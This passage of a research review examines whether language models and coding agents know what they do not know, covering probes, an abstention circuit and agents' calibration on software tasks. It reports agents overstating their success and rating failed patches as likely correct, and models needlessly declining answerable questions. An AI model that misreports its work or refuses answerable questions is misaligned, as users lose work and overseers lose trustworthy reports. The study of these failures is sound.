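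The researchers also planted the errors instead of waiting for the models to make them, and kept only problems on which the models had already failed to object. The results therefore don't show how often agents overlook their own mistakes in normal use. They also don't apply equally to all models. In a smaller check, DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason by reinforcement learning, explicitly corrected the claim every time, whatever its source.

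### How far earlier errors carry forward

A wrong step in a model's reasoning does not usually ruin its answer, which suggests that models do not simply rely on whatever they have written. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) tested this on questions that a model had answered correctly, by altering one step of its reasoning and making it continue from there. The model bypassed the error without mentioning it in 45% of cases, corrected it in 27%, and carried it through to a wrong answer in 28%.

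This counts against a strong version of the explanation, but reasoning problems are an easy case because the question contains everything the model needs to work out the step again (in Ortega and colleagues' terms, θ is visible). An agent that has misstated the contents of an unread file can't recover them by reasoning, so the same experiment with missing files might well give a higher figure.

*Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found a more persistent effect. Across 11 models and 8 reasoning tasks, putting failed attempts in the context lowered performance by 10–20%, and the new attempts tended to contain errors with a similar structure. The effect remained even when the models were told that the attempts were wrong, or successfully verified this themselves. A model that only mistook its earlier answer for evidence should stop relying on it after learning that it was wrong,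 so some of the damage must come from something else, perhaps a tendency to copy patterns in the context whether or not they are correct.

*Pigeonholing* (2026) reports that earlier errors, whether the model's own or a user's, can mislead models even on questions they would otherwise answer confidently. Experiments that use only the model's own errors therefore can't distinguish self-delusion from this more general weakness.

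*Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) isolates the influence of a model's own answer more cleanly. The researchers placed "Yes" or "No" in the model's previous turn and measured how much this shifted its answer to a second, distinct question. Nothing in the conversation asked the model to be consistent. They also found an internal direction associated with this influence and shifted the model's activity along it by a fixed amount. This moved the second answer the opposite way for 0–21% of questions in three base models and 14–49% in their instruction-trained versions. Post-training evidently changes how a model uses its earlier answers, not just how strongly they influence it.

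### What should happen after a claim is written

The self-evidence explanation predicts that writing a claim raises a model's confidence in it, even if nothing else has changed. Researchers could ask an agent without access to the server's file how likely the port is to be 8080, let it write a report that names that port, and then ask again. The probability should rise, as it rose from one half to one after the model chose a box. A gap in stored knowledge would not explain this rise, and neither would a reward that depends only on whether the final answer is right. A reward for sounding consistent might, so the test would work best on a base model, or on a model whose training rewards are known to the researchers.

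Editing the transcript would test the cause more directly. Suppose an agent has written "8080" without reading the file. Researchers could make three copies of the run at that point, leaving the number in one, changing it to 3000 in another and deleting the sentence from the last. All three would use the same model and tools. If the agent treats its own output as information, its later commands and explanations should follow whichever number is in the transcript, and it should be most likely to open the file when there is no number. To test whether the agent would copy a number from any source, researchers could add versions in which a user guesses the same number. If the explanation is right, the user's guess should influence the agent less than its own statement, even though neither is based on the file.

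If models treat their own output as information, unsupported claims should also build on one another during stretches in which the agent writes a lot and observes little. A tool return that reveals the missing fact should break the chain, but an equally long return with no useful content should not. Rare facts and rewards for guessing can explain why an agent makes several separate errors in a long run, but they don't predict that deleting the first error would prevent the others.

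## Do models know what they do not know?

In this section, a model "knows" what it does not know if its internal state differs, in a usable way, between questions it can answer and questions it can't. When an agent writes "8080" without opening the file, the model may have had no internal sign that the number was a guess, or it may have had one that had too little effect on what it wrote. The remedy depends on which is true. Rewarding abstention can teach a model to decline whenever such a sign is present, but without one the model can only decline at random or refuse whole classes of question.

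Researchers look for this difference in a model's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer as it processes text. They often use a linear probe, a classifier that predicts some property, such as whether a name is real, from a weighted sum of activations. If the probe works on new examples, the activations contain the information, but the model may not use it.

### Predicting which questions a model can answer

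Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, trained models to predict whether they could answer a question correctly. They sampled repeated answers to each question and measured the share that were right. They then added an extra output to the model and trained it to predict this share from the question alone. They called the prediction P(IK), the probability that "I know". When trained only on trivia, P(IK) also helped to separate the mathematics and programming problems a model could solve from those it couldn't, but its probabilities were poorly calibrated on these new tasks.

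A model trained to predict its own success might learn only which questions are hard for models in general. To test this, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of roughly equal ability with different pretraining data. Each model was somewhat better at predicting its own success than the other's, so some of what it had learned was specific to its own abilities. But swapping the training targets between the two models had only a small effect, which suggests that much of the prediction was based on general difficulty.

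In *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024) studied uncertainty about the next word in ordinary text. After "Vänern is", a model should be uncertain because many words would fit. After "Vänern is the largest lake in", it should be uncertain only if it lacks the fact. They used a larger model to tell the two cases apart. If a small model is uncertain about a word and a much larger one is nearly certain, the small model probably lacks knowledge.

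"Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models" describes a linear probe trained on the activations of LLaMA 7B, a small model from Meta, to predict whether the 65B version would be nearly certain of a word. The words were chosen so that the small model was similarly unsure about all of them. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.93 on Wikipedia articles, against 0.54 for a rule based on how unsure the small model was. The activations therefore contained information about the kind of uncertainty, beyond its amount. A similar probe, trained on Wikipedia with the 30B model as the reference, still scored 0.82 on computer code.

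Both studies support the view that models have some self-knowledge, but both needed extra training to extract it. The probe also predicts another model's confidence, and a larger model can be confidently wrong.

### Familiar names and refusals

More recent work has found signals that affect a model's behaviour without such training. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked small Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They examined the models' activations with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks them into many features, only a few of which are active at once. One feature was active on names the model recognised, such as "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men". Another was active on names it did not recognise, such as "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

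These features influence whether the model answers. Ferrando and colleagues asked the chat version of the smaller model 100 questions about unknown entities while strengthening the unfamiliar-name feature, and the model refused almost every time. When they removed the feature's direction from the model's weights, refusals became much rarer. The effects were weaker in two larger models. The researchers had originally found the features in the base model, before any training to refuse, so post-training seems to have attached refusals to a signal that already existed.

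The same features had much less influence on what the model said about its own knowledge. When Ferrando and colleagues asked whether it was sure it knew an entity, the model leaned towards "yes" even for unknown entities, and strengthening or weakening the features changed this answer only slightly.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features that lead the model to say it can't answer are active by default, and features for familiar people and topics suppress them. The model answers when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays but declines when asked about Michael Batkin, an unknown name. When the researchers switched on the familiar-name features for Batkin, the model said that he plays chess.

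A half-familiar name can cause the same error without any intervention. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous deep-learning paper that he did not write. Several familiar-name features were weakly active, and when Anthropic's researchers suppressed them, the model eventually declined to answer. Recognising his name had weakened the refusal, even though the model could not recall a paper by him. Anthropic cautions that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts.

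Familiarity is therefore an imperfect substitute for knowing a particular fact. It also can't be used to detect errors that a model makes in one context but not another, because the name is equally familiar in both.

### Base models that name a place anyway

If post-training teaches refusal, a base model should have a signal of what it does not know but make little use of it. In *Toward a Gricean Retreat*, Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco (2026) found this in Pythia, a family of base models with a public training corpus. They gave the models sentences to complete, such as "Allan Peiper was born in". A speaker who did not know that Peiper, an Australian cyclist, was born in Victoria could still say "Australia" or "a region in his country". Srinivas and colleagues call this a Gricean retreat, after the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that cooperative speakers give as much information as they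 can without saying more than they know.

The researchers created unknown people and companies by replacing real names with invented ones of a similar kind. In a sample checked against the training corpus, the median real name appeared between 112 and 1,989 times, depending on the type of fact, and the median invented name appeared at most twice. In models with more than two billion parameters, a linear probe distinguished real names from invented ones with an AUROC above 0.9. Another probe could predict whether the model was about to give a specific or a general completion.

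The models nevertheless mostly gave specific completions for both kinds of name. An early slip in wording might have forced these completions, so Srinivas and colleagues also compared the probabilities of prewritten endings. The larger models still gave a wrong specific ending a higher probability than a correct general one. This comparison is less convincing than it looks because "a region in his country" is an odd way to end a sentence about a birthplace, and its low probability may only reflect how rarely people write it.

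The finding fits well with the statistical explanation that a base model imitates writers who had looked the fact up. Rewards for guessing cannot have caused the behaviour, because these models had no post-training. But the study compares real names with invented ones, so it tests whether a model recognises a person, not whether it has learned where that person was born.

### The commit-abstain circuit

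Post-trained models can decline to answer, but it is unclear why they often don't. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, using three sets of questions, some of them unanswerable. One set includes questions with no definitive answer. SQuAD 2.0 pairs questions with passages that may not contain the answer. MuSiQue questions require facts from several documents, one of which may be missing.

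Just before the model writes its first word, every token has a score, or logit. Nguyen and colleagues define the commit-abstain margin as

Δ is the highest logit of any token that begins an answer minus the highest logit of any token that begins a phrase such as "I don't know".

A positive margin means the model leans towards answering. On one unanswerable question, a small Qwen model had a margin of 3.25. Because logits are logarithmic, this margin means the model's favoured opening for an answer was about 26 times as probable as its favoured opening for an abstention. The sign of the margin matched whether the models went on to answer or abstain in 97.6% of cases.

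The margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.81, but it was still positive for 27% of the unanswerable ones. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the models have information about whether a question can be answered but fail to act on it.

To find out where the failure arises, they used the fact that a model's layers add their outputs to a running total. The margin is therefore approximately a sum of contributions from individual components. These are attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and feed-forward blocks, which process each position separately. The researchers then searched for the components that matter:

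1. They attached an adjustable gate to each component and trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones.
2. They continued this training while pushing all the gates closed. Components whose gates stayed open count as promoting commitment.
3. They went back to the gates from step 1 and pushed them all open instead. Components whose gates stayed closed count as promoting abstention.

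The circuit consists of the components that resisted either push, which made up 5.2% of all components in the median model. Those that promote committing to an answer were concentrated in earlier layers. Even on questions that the models correctly declined, the margin in favor of answering rose through the first 80% of the layers and only then dropped sharply. On this account, models give unsupported answers when the late drop is too small to cancel the earlier rise.

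The researchers tested the effect of the abstention components by multiplying their output by up to three. This mostly traded one kind of error for another. Unsupported answers fell from 29.6% to 19.7% of unanswerable questions, but the models also declined more of the questions they could have answered, with false abstentions rising from 32.0% to 41.5%.

Removing the commitment components made the models abstain less often, which complicates the picture of two opposing forces. Switches from abstaining to answering far outnumbered the reverse, at 31.7% to 3.4%, and the margin became much worse at separating answerable from unanswerable questions. These components evidently carry information about whether a question has an answer, as well as pushing the model to answer.

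Nguyen and colleagues then trained a small classifier to read the circuit's contributions and decide whether the model should answer. The decisions improved as follows:

| | Model's own margin | Classifier reading the circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 69.2% | 81.4% |
| Answerable questions declined | 32.0% | 12.7% |
| Unanswerable questions answered | 29.6% | about 24.5% |

The last figure in the table is calculated from the other averages, which imply that half the questions were unanswerable. Most of the improvement came from preventing needless refusals, and unsupported answers fell by only about a sixth. A stricter threshold would prevent more unsupported answers but cause more needless refusals. The classifier also learned from labelled examples, which the model did not have, and its advantage shrank to 6.9 percentage points on two unfamiliar sets of questions. The experiment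 is good evidence that models don't use all the information they have about whether they can answer a question. But the classifier still got nearly a fifth of the decisions wrong, so the unused information it could detect accounts for only about 40% of the original errors.

### Whether models act on their confidence

Models make some use of their internal confidence. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, turned 1,000 SimpleQA questions into multiple-choice questions with four options. They recorded the probability each model assigned to its chosen answer, then asked the questions again with a fifth option to abstain. In GPT-4o, low confidence in the first round predicted abstention in the second far better than question difficulty did.

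To test whether confidence affects abstention, Kumaran and colleagues compared the activations of Gemma 3 27B on high-confidence and low-confidence questions. They then added the difference to the model's activations on new questions, or subtracted it. The model abstained on 66.5% of questions under the strongest push towards low confidence and 7.0% under the strongest push towards high confidence. Most of the effect came through changes in the model's confidence in its options, rather than in its rule for when to abstain.

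Gemma acted on its confidence here, but that confidence contained little information about which answers were right. When it declined two thirds of the questions, 59.2% of its answers were correct, compared with 53.7% when it answered nearly everything. A linear probe on its activations separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.59, slightly worse than the 0.62 for its answer probabilities.

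GPT-4o had the opposite problem. On a separate set of questions, its answer probabilities distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.90. It got 637 of the 1,000 questions right when it had to answer them all. When it could abstain, it answered 434 and got 300 (69%) right. If its confidence values roughly follow bell curves, it would have got more than 90% right by answering the 434 questions on which it was most confident. Assuming its answers stayed the same, it also declined more than 300 questions that it would have answered correctly.

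The prompt may explain part of this. It included a warning to GPT-4o that some questions might have no correct option, although all of them did. The model therefore had a reason to decline even when its confidence was high. Still, the results for the two models show that models can differ in whether they know what they do not know, even on the same test. A better abstention policy could help GPT-4o a great deal and Gemma hardly at all.

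### Between well known and unknown

Many of the impressive results above come from comparing extremes. Ferrando and colleagues counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if the model got them all wrong, and they discarded everything in between. Ahdritz and colleagues left a gap between their probe's two classes to avoid ambiguous cases. Srinivas and colleagues compared names that mostly appear many times in the training corpus with names that hardly appear at all.

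These are reasonable ways to find a signal, but they provide little evidence of how well it works near the knowledge boundary. Suppose a model recognises 40 famous people and answers one question about each correctly. It gets 40 questions about invented people wrong, and of 20 questions about minor figures, it gets ten right and ten wrong. Suppose too that an internal signal is high for the famous people, low for the invented ones and at the same middling value for all the minor figures. The signal's AUROC is 1.0 if researchers leave out the minor figures and 0.98 over all 100 questions. Among the minor figures alone it is 0.5, no better than chance, and an agent that declines to answer questions about invented people will make all its remaining errors on these minor figures.

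Tests closer to the boundary give lower numbers. Gemma's 0.59 comes from hard questions about real people and events. When Ferrando and colleagues looked for features that separated right from wrong answers among questions a chat model had chosen to answer, the best one reached 0.73. These experiments used different models and questions, so the drop does not prove that the signal weakens near the boundary. A direct test would use one model and one kind of fact, vary how often the facts appeared in training, and report the AUROC for each frequency.

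A model's wording is an even weaker guide to whether its answer is right. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models hedged in 24.7% of wrong answers and 11.1% of right ones. The level of certainty in their wording distinguished right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.56.

### Certainty about a hidden chess piece

Models also make confident errors when the information they can observe does not settle the question. Joshi (2026), in *Confident at the moment of action*, had models play a version of chess in which a player wins by capturing the opponent's royal piece. Each player can secretly make a different piece royal. On every turn, the model chose a move and stated how likely each of the opponent's pieces was to be the royal one. The software recorded which piece was actually royal.

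Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, made 62 captures on squares where it had estimated a more than 50% chance of finding the royal piece, and it was right once. Four other configurations did better, but on very few captures: GPT-5-mini was right in 2 of 14, Gemini 3 Flash in 7 of 24, the same model with a larger token budget in 4 of 10, and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 4 of 8.

The game is a good test of overconfidence because the royal piece's location was very hard to infer. Once the rules no longer fixed which piece was royal, no predictor that Joshi tried reliably beat assigning equal probability to each of the opponent's pieces, not even a program with access to the game's internal state. A well-calibrated player would therefore have spread its probability across many pieces. At the moment of capture, Flash-Lite's Brier score (higher is worse) was about seven times the score for equal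 probabilities.

The figure of 1 in 62 somewhat exaggerates the problem. A correct capture ends the game, so each game can contribute only one success but several failures. Pieces that are easy to capture are also less likely to be the royal one. Joshi also reports that another benchmark had ranked Flash-Lite the worst calibrated of fifteen models. None of this justifies a stated confidence above 50% when the evidence barely distinguishes one piece from another.

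The model's moves also had little to do with its stated beliefs. In one game, it assigned a 70% probability to the royal piece being on one square, 20% to another and none to a third. It then captured the piece on the third square for ordinary tactical reasons and won because that was the royal piece. An evaluation based only on results would have counted the game as a success.

### A familiar name and an unread file

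What an agent knows depends on its transcript as well as its training. Suppose a programmer asks which port the company's nginx server uses. Nginx is a widely used web server, so a familiar-name feature will probably be active whether or not the agent has opened the configuration file. The feature reflects what the model learned about nginx in training, which includes common default ports but not this server's setting. If the feature suppresses "I can't answer", as Karpathy's name did, it could make the agent more likely to invent a port number.

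A signal suited to agents would instead have to reflect whether the answer requires the file, whether the agent called a tool to read it, whether the call succeeded, and whether the returned text contains the setting. Ferrando and colleagues warn that the self-knowledge they found may be specific to recalling facts.

Several experiments test whether models register that information is missing from what they have in front of them.

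| Experiment | What may be missing | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Kadavath and colleagues | A source text for a trivia question | A trained prediction of success |
| Nguyen and colleagues | The answer, or one of the documents needed for it | Activations and the choice to answer |
| *Wrong with Confidence* | What the question refers to | Answers and their wording |
| Joshi | The location of a hidden piece | Stated probabilities and moves |
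| Bronder | A table entry that one tool call would reveal | Tool calls and answers |

The results are mixed. P(IK) rose when Kadavath and colleagues put relevant source material in the context, although they had trained it only on questions without such material. A model's prediction of whether it knows an answer can therefore take account of information in its context as well as stored knowledge, at least when the model sees a whole relevant text. In the work by Nguyen and colleagues, the margin's AUROC ranged from 0.64 for one model on SQuAD 2.0 to 0.91 for another on the questions with missing documents.

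Models did badly when a question didn't identify its subject, for example by asking when "the bridge" opened without saying which bridge. In *Wrong with Confidence*, models attempted to answer such questions 471 times, and 52% of those answers were wrong. Only 27 of the 471 answers first stated an assumption or pointed out the missing information. In other cases the models asked for clarification, so they sometimes detected the problem.

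Bronder's tasks are closest to an agent's situation. The candidates were fictitious, so Qwen could not rely on familiarity with them. It still usually fetched the missing value, so something in its computation must have registered that the value was missing. But Qwen did not always use this information. It gave its answer about Lucas just after noting that Emma's value was unconfirmed, which shows the failure as clearly as any of the probe results. However, the table explicitly marked the value as missing, while a file the agent has not opened leaves no such mark in the transcript.

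None of these five experiments examines a model's internal states during a run in which it skipped a file or a tool call failed. The closest are the reading tests of Nguyen and colleagues, but they test whether a model notices that a passage lacks the answer, not whether it notices that it never opened the file. After a failed call, the transcript may contain an error message, an empty return or a plausible but wrong value. An internal signal could reflect an error message or an empty return, but it cannot reliably detect a wrong value if nothing in the transcript or in stored knowledge conflicts with it. Showing that the signal exists would not be enough, since agents sometimes notice a bad return and use it anyway. An agent's forecast of its own success can't isolate the signal, because the forecast also depends on how hard the rest of the task is.

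A suitable experiment would vary familiarity and access separately. Researchers could ask an agent for a port number in the settings file of either nginx or an invented program. The agent would have read the file in some runs, tried and failed to read it in others, and not tried in the rest. Researchers could train a probe to distinguish the runs in which the agent had seen the setting, then test it on different tools and file formats. A probe that had learned only familiarity would give nginx a high score even when the agent had not read the file. If the probe tracked access for both programs, researchers could strengthen that signal in the activations just before the agent answers and see whether the agent opens the file.

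## How agents' confidence compares with their success

A coding agent asked to fix a bug returns changed code, usually with a message saying the bug is fixed. Researchers can measure how reliable these messages are by asking the agent for its probability of success and then running tests it hasn't seen. In most of these experiments, the agents' estimates are much higher than their actual success rates.

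### Estimates before, during and after the work

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on 100 randomly chosen tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of software problems that typically require changes to several files. A separate agent running on the same model estimated the chance of success. This agent could read the code but not run it.

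Before the work, the estimating agent saw only the task description and the existing code. During the work, it saw the run up to the 25%, 50% or 75% mark. Afterwards, it saw the finished patch (the proposed code changes). Each table cell gives the mean estimate, then the AUROC, for which 0.5 is chance. Some of the means were calculated from the published gaps between estimates and success rates.

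| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks actually solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Before the work | 70%, 0.62 | 99%, 0.53 | 64%, 0.64 |
| A quarter of the way through | 67%, 0.53 | 87%, 0.49 | 58%, 0.62 |
| Halfway through | 63%, 0.51 | 80%, 0.64 | 37%, 0.52 |
| Three quarters of the way through | 47%, 0.53 | 67%, 0.64 | 17%, 0.52 |
| After the work | 73%, 0.58 | 77%, 0.51 | 61%, 0.55 |
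| After the work, told to find bugs | 61%, 0.55 | 62%, 0.57 | 47%, 0.64 |

The estimates for finished patches were too high by 34 to 55 percentage points. Always answering "35%", GPT's overall success rate, would give a Brier score of 0.23 (lower is better), compared with 0.40 for GPT's own reviews. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed tasks put the chance of success at 70% or higher, while only 11% of those for solved tasks put it below 30%.

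For all three models, estimates made before the work were slightly better at separating successes from failures than estimates made after it. None of the differences is statistically significant, because each model solved only 22 to 35 tasks. For example, the AUROC of Claude's estimates before the work has a 95% confidence interval from 0.49 to 0.78. Still, it is surprising that seeing the finished patch didn't clearly help, since the later reviewer also had everything the earlier one had.

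Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch distracts from what made the task difficult. One task was to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. Before the work, the estimating agent gave a 45% chance of success and said the main risk was not knowing the exact name the browser engine used for the setting. After seeing the patch, the reviewer found the logic sound and gave an 82% chance, but the patch failed. Any patch for this task has to use some name for the setting, so the presence of a name in the code is no evidence that it is correct.

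This seems to fit the self-evidence explanation, except that the reviewer received the patch as input rather than writing it in the same run. However, the averages give the explanation little support. Mean confidence was only three points higher after the work than before it for GPT, and it fell for the other two models.

Models' overconfidence isn't explained by their favouring their own work. In a smaller test with 25 tasks, GPT rated its own patches 23 points higher than Gemini's, but Gemini also rated GPT's patches higher than its own. GPT had solved more tasks in the main experiment, so both reviewers may have recognised better work.

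### Doubts that do not predict failure

Confidence fell during the work in 97% of Claude's runs and 71% of GPT's. The average estimates for eventual successes and failures stayed within five points of each other, so a drop in confidence would be little help to a developer deciding which runs to stop early. Claude's confidence fell more in successful runs (by 46 points) than in failed ones (by 38). Gemini was a partial exception, as its discrimination between successes and failures improved from chance to 0.64 by the halfway point.

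Claude's mean estimate of the chance of success was 17% near the end of the run and 61% once the patch was complete. Seeing the finished patch may have raised its confidence, but some of the rise may also come from a change in the prompt. The prompt during the run told the agent to consider signs of confusion, while the later one asked it to review a patch and estimate the chance that the patch was correct.

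Barkan, Black and Sourbut found the opposite trend in an earlier experiment, reported in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025). They gave ten models 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and asked for a probability of success after every tool call. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident. The Sonnet models quickly gained confidence in runs that would succeed, so their discrimination (how well their confidence separated successes from failures) improved at first. Their confidence then rose slowly in runs that would fail, and discrimination dropped below its starting level.

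Most of the OpenAI models in that study got better at telling successes from failures as they went. More evidence can therefore help agents judge their success, but it doesn't consistently raise or lower their confidence. The two studies differed in their models, their tasks and who gave the estimate. Barkan and colleagues asked the working agent about its own run, while the later study used a separate agent to inspect the run. An agent may be less likely than an outside reader to question an approach it has just chosen, but neither experiment tested this directly.

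### Hard tasks and bad attempts

*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) separates three reasons a confidence score can rank runs correctly: the task may be easy, this attempt may be going well, or the step number may predict the outcome. In three simulated environments, a predictor that used only the step number and the length of the model's output reached an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.86.

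Isolating the quality of an attempt requires comparing successful and failed attempts at the same task and step. Hathidara did this with a small model trained to predict its own success. From the first step, the model's predictions identified many of the tasks it would fail, but they were much worse at distinguishing good attempts from bad ones at the same task.

This could explain why the patches helped so little in the experiment by Kaddour and colleagues. They used one attempt per task, so their AUROC mixes task difficulty with the quality of the attempt. An agent can often judge difficulty from the task description. If it is poor at judging attempts, seeing the finished patch will add little to that.

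A capable model can read a finished attempt and judge, better than chance, whether it succeeded. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) had a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, attempt each of 100 command-line tasks 32 times. A randomly chosen attempt passed 42% of the time. The attempts Qwen picked as best passed 54% of the time, and those the larger GLM-5.2 picked from the same set passed 65% of the time. Picking a passing attempt whenever there was one would have reached 85%.

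Finished work can mislead an agent about whether it succeeded. On one harder task, Qwen predicted an 18% chance of success before starting, succeeded in one of 32 attempts, and then judged 31 of the 32 to be successful. On another task, Qwen and GLM-5.2 both predicted an 88% chance of success, but Qwen failed all 32 times and GLM-5.2 succeeded 26 times, so their forecasts evidently did not reflect the large difference in their abilities on that task.

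### Telling the reviewer to find bugs

Kaddour and colleagues also tried an adversarial review, in which the agent had to look for bugs, gaps and unusual cases before giving its estimate. One failed patch was meant to add a missing identifier to a library catalogue's search results. The ordinary reviewer judged the one-line change sensible and gave it an 85% chance of success. The adversarial reviewer followed the data further, found that another function would still drop the identifier, and gave the patch a 25% chance.

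Adversarial review reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. It also cost $0.52 per task instead of $0.23. The ECE may have fallen because reviewers found real faults, but lowering every estimate by the same amount would also reduce an overconfident agent's ECE.

Adversarial review lowered GPT's estimates almost uniformly, by 11 points for patches that passed and 12 points for patches that failed, and discrimination did not improve. Gemini's and Claude's estimates fell more for patches that failed than for patches that passed (18 points against 5 for Gemini, and 16 against 8 for Claude). Neither difference is statistically significant, though both are in the direction one would expect if these reviewers were finding real bugs.

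A cheaper way to correct a uniform bias is Platt scaling, which converts each original score s into a new probability

q = 1 / (1 + e^−(as + b)),

with a and b chosen to fit known outcomes. Applied to GPT's ordinary reviews, it reduced the ECE to 0.01, far below the 0.30 that adversarial review achieved. If a is positive, the formula preserves the order of the estimates, so the AUROC stays at 0.58.

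With discrimination that weak, the fitted curve should be almost flat and give most patches a probability near 35%, which would hardly help the programmer decide which to accept. The figure of 0.01 is also probably optimistic for new work. In a fresh sample of 100 tasks, GPT's success rate would typically differ from 35% by about five points by chance, and it could differ by much more on easier or harder tasks.

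When estimates were combined, the better-calibrated combination was also worse at separating successes from failures. When Kaddour and colleagues took the lower of GPT's estimates from before and after the work, the ECE fell to 0.32, but the AUROC was only 0.57. Taking the higher estimate gave a worse ECE, 0.44, but the best AUROC for GPT, 0.68. The less accurate probabilities may therefore be more useful for choosing which patches to review first, though a sample of 100 tasks leaves this uncertain.

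Asking several models would not have solved the problem. Before work began, all three models agreed in 87% of cases on whether a task would succeed, usually because all three predicted success. Only 13% of these unanimous predictions were right. With adversarial review, the models agreed in 44% of cases and were right in 38% of those.

### Agents that pay for their failures

Overconfidence matters most when an agent can decline a task and failing is worse than declining. In another experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered models a series of nine contracts to write short Python programs. Models earned $1 for a correct program and lost $1 for an incorrect one. To maximise its expected profit, a model should accept a contract only when its chance of success is above 50%.

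The researchers chose the tasks so that each model could solve half of them. Accepting every contract or declining every contract would therefore earn nothing on average, while a model that predicted its results perfectly would earn 50 cents per contract. The models saw the outcomes of their earlier attempts and were warned in their instructions that a failed contract was a sign of overconfidence.

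GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and made almost no profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet learned to accept only about half of the contracts, which raised its profits because its ranking of the tasks was already better than chance. It did not get better at telling which tasks it would complete, and its stated probabilities of success fell only somewhat. All the models remained overconfident, even after failing repeatedly.

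Barkan and colleagues found that the models' choices depended closely on whether their stated probabilities were above or below a threshold. They conclude that the models made roughly rational decisions from estimates that were too high. The answer format may have strengthened the link between probability and choice, because each model wrote its decision immediately after its probability and could make the two agree. If the conclusion is right, more accurate estimates should directly improve decisions about when to stop or ask for help.

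### Newer models

More capable models are not always better calibrated. In a third experiment by Barkan and colleagues, which used 1,140 short programming tasks, every model overestimated how well it would do before starting. Overconfidence fell steadily as general ability rose among the Claude models, but not among the GPT or Llama models.

Overconfidence was still common in 2026. Suvarna and colleagues tested models on two sets of command-line tasks. GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 points on one set and 15 on the other, and Qwen3.5-9B by 38 and 41. All the models lowered their forecasts on the harder set, but by less than their success rates fell.

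Agents' overconfidence on a test has to shrink as their scores approach the maximum, so a smaller gap between confidence and success does not necessarily mean that they judge their own work better. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked agents that had rebuilt programs from scratch to score their own work out of 100. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated their work by about 20 points, and their self-assigned scores were only weakly related to how well they had done. The newer Opus 5 mostly underrated its work, but its actual score averaged 96.8%, so even if it had always claimed a perfect result, it would have been only about three points too high on average.

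The gap between confidence and success reappears on much harder problems. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of settling. After they removed problems that were already solved or badly stated, 87 remained. The model's mean forecast for these was 61.7%, but it settled nine, or 10.3%.

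Its ranking was still useful, with an AUROC of 0.71. It settled four of the 17 conjectures it had rated at 75% or higher (24%) and five of the other 70 (7%). GPT-5.2-Codex, by contrast, had accurate probabilities after Platt scaling but ranked tasks poorly. The gap between forecasts and results on the conjectures is partly due to how the model chose them. Picking tasks with high forecasts tends to select those whose forecasts are too high, and with a minimum forecast of 50%, the mean could not be below 50%.

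*Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026) studied agents that built models to forecast financial returns and estimated the probability that the models would beat a simple benchmark on later data. When three commercial agents concluded that returns were predictable, they gave average probabilities of 59%, 69% and 66%, but their models beat the benchmark only 41%, 48% and 35% of the time. Adding the stated probabilities to the agents' yes-or-no conclusions hardly improved predictions of which models would succeed.

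### Search results and program output

The kind of evidence an agent receives may also affect its confidence. In the experiments with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct described earlier, Xuan and colleagues compared search with a code interpreter. They measured average confidence on questions that the model got wrong under all three conditions, so the figures in each row of the table are for the same questions.

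| Questions and tool | No tool | Tool with a prompt only | Tool after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, search | 0.879 | 0.901 | 0.948 |
| HotpotQA, search | 0.859 | 0.911 | 0.967 |
| AIME 2024, code | 0.968 | 0.915 | 0.868 |
| AIME 2025, code | 0.968 | 0.904 | 0.879 |
| MATH-500, code | 0.971 | 0.913 | 0.890 |

Agents' confidence in wrong answers rose when they used search and fell when they used code. Xuan and colleagues attribute the difference to the feedback each tool gives. A faulty program often produces an error message, from which the agent can learn that something is wrong. A search engine nearly always returns results, and irrelevant pages may share enough words with the question to seem to support the answer. The agent may also treat searching as proof that it has checked its answer.

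The pattern is consistent across five sets of questions, but the experiment can't establish its cause. The search agents answered factual questions, while the code agents solved mathematics problems, on which confidence started at about 0.97 and had almost no room to rise. The two kinds of agent were also trained differently, and on Natural Questions about two thirds of the increase in confidence came with the training rather than the tool.

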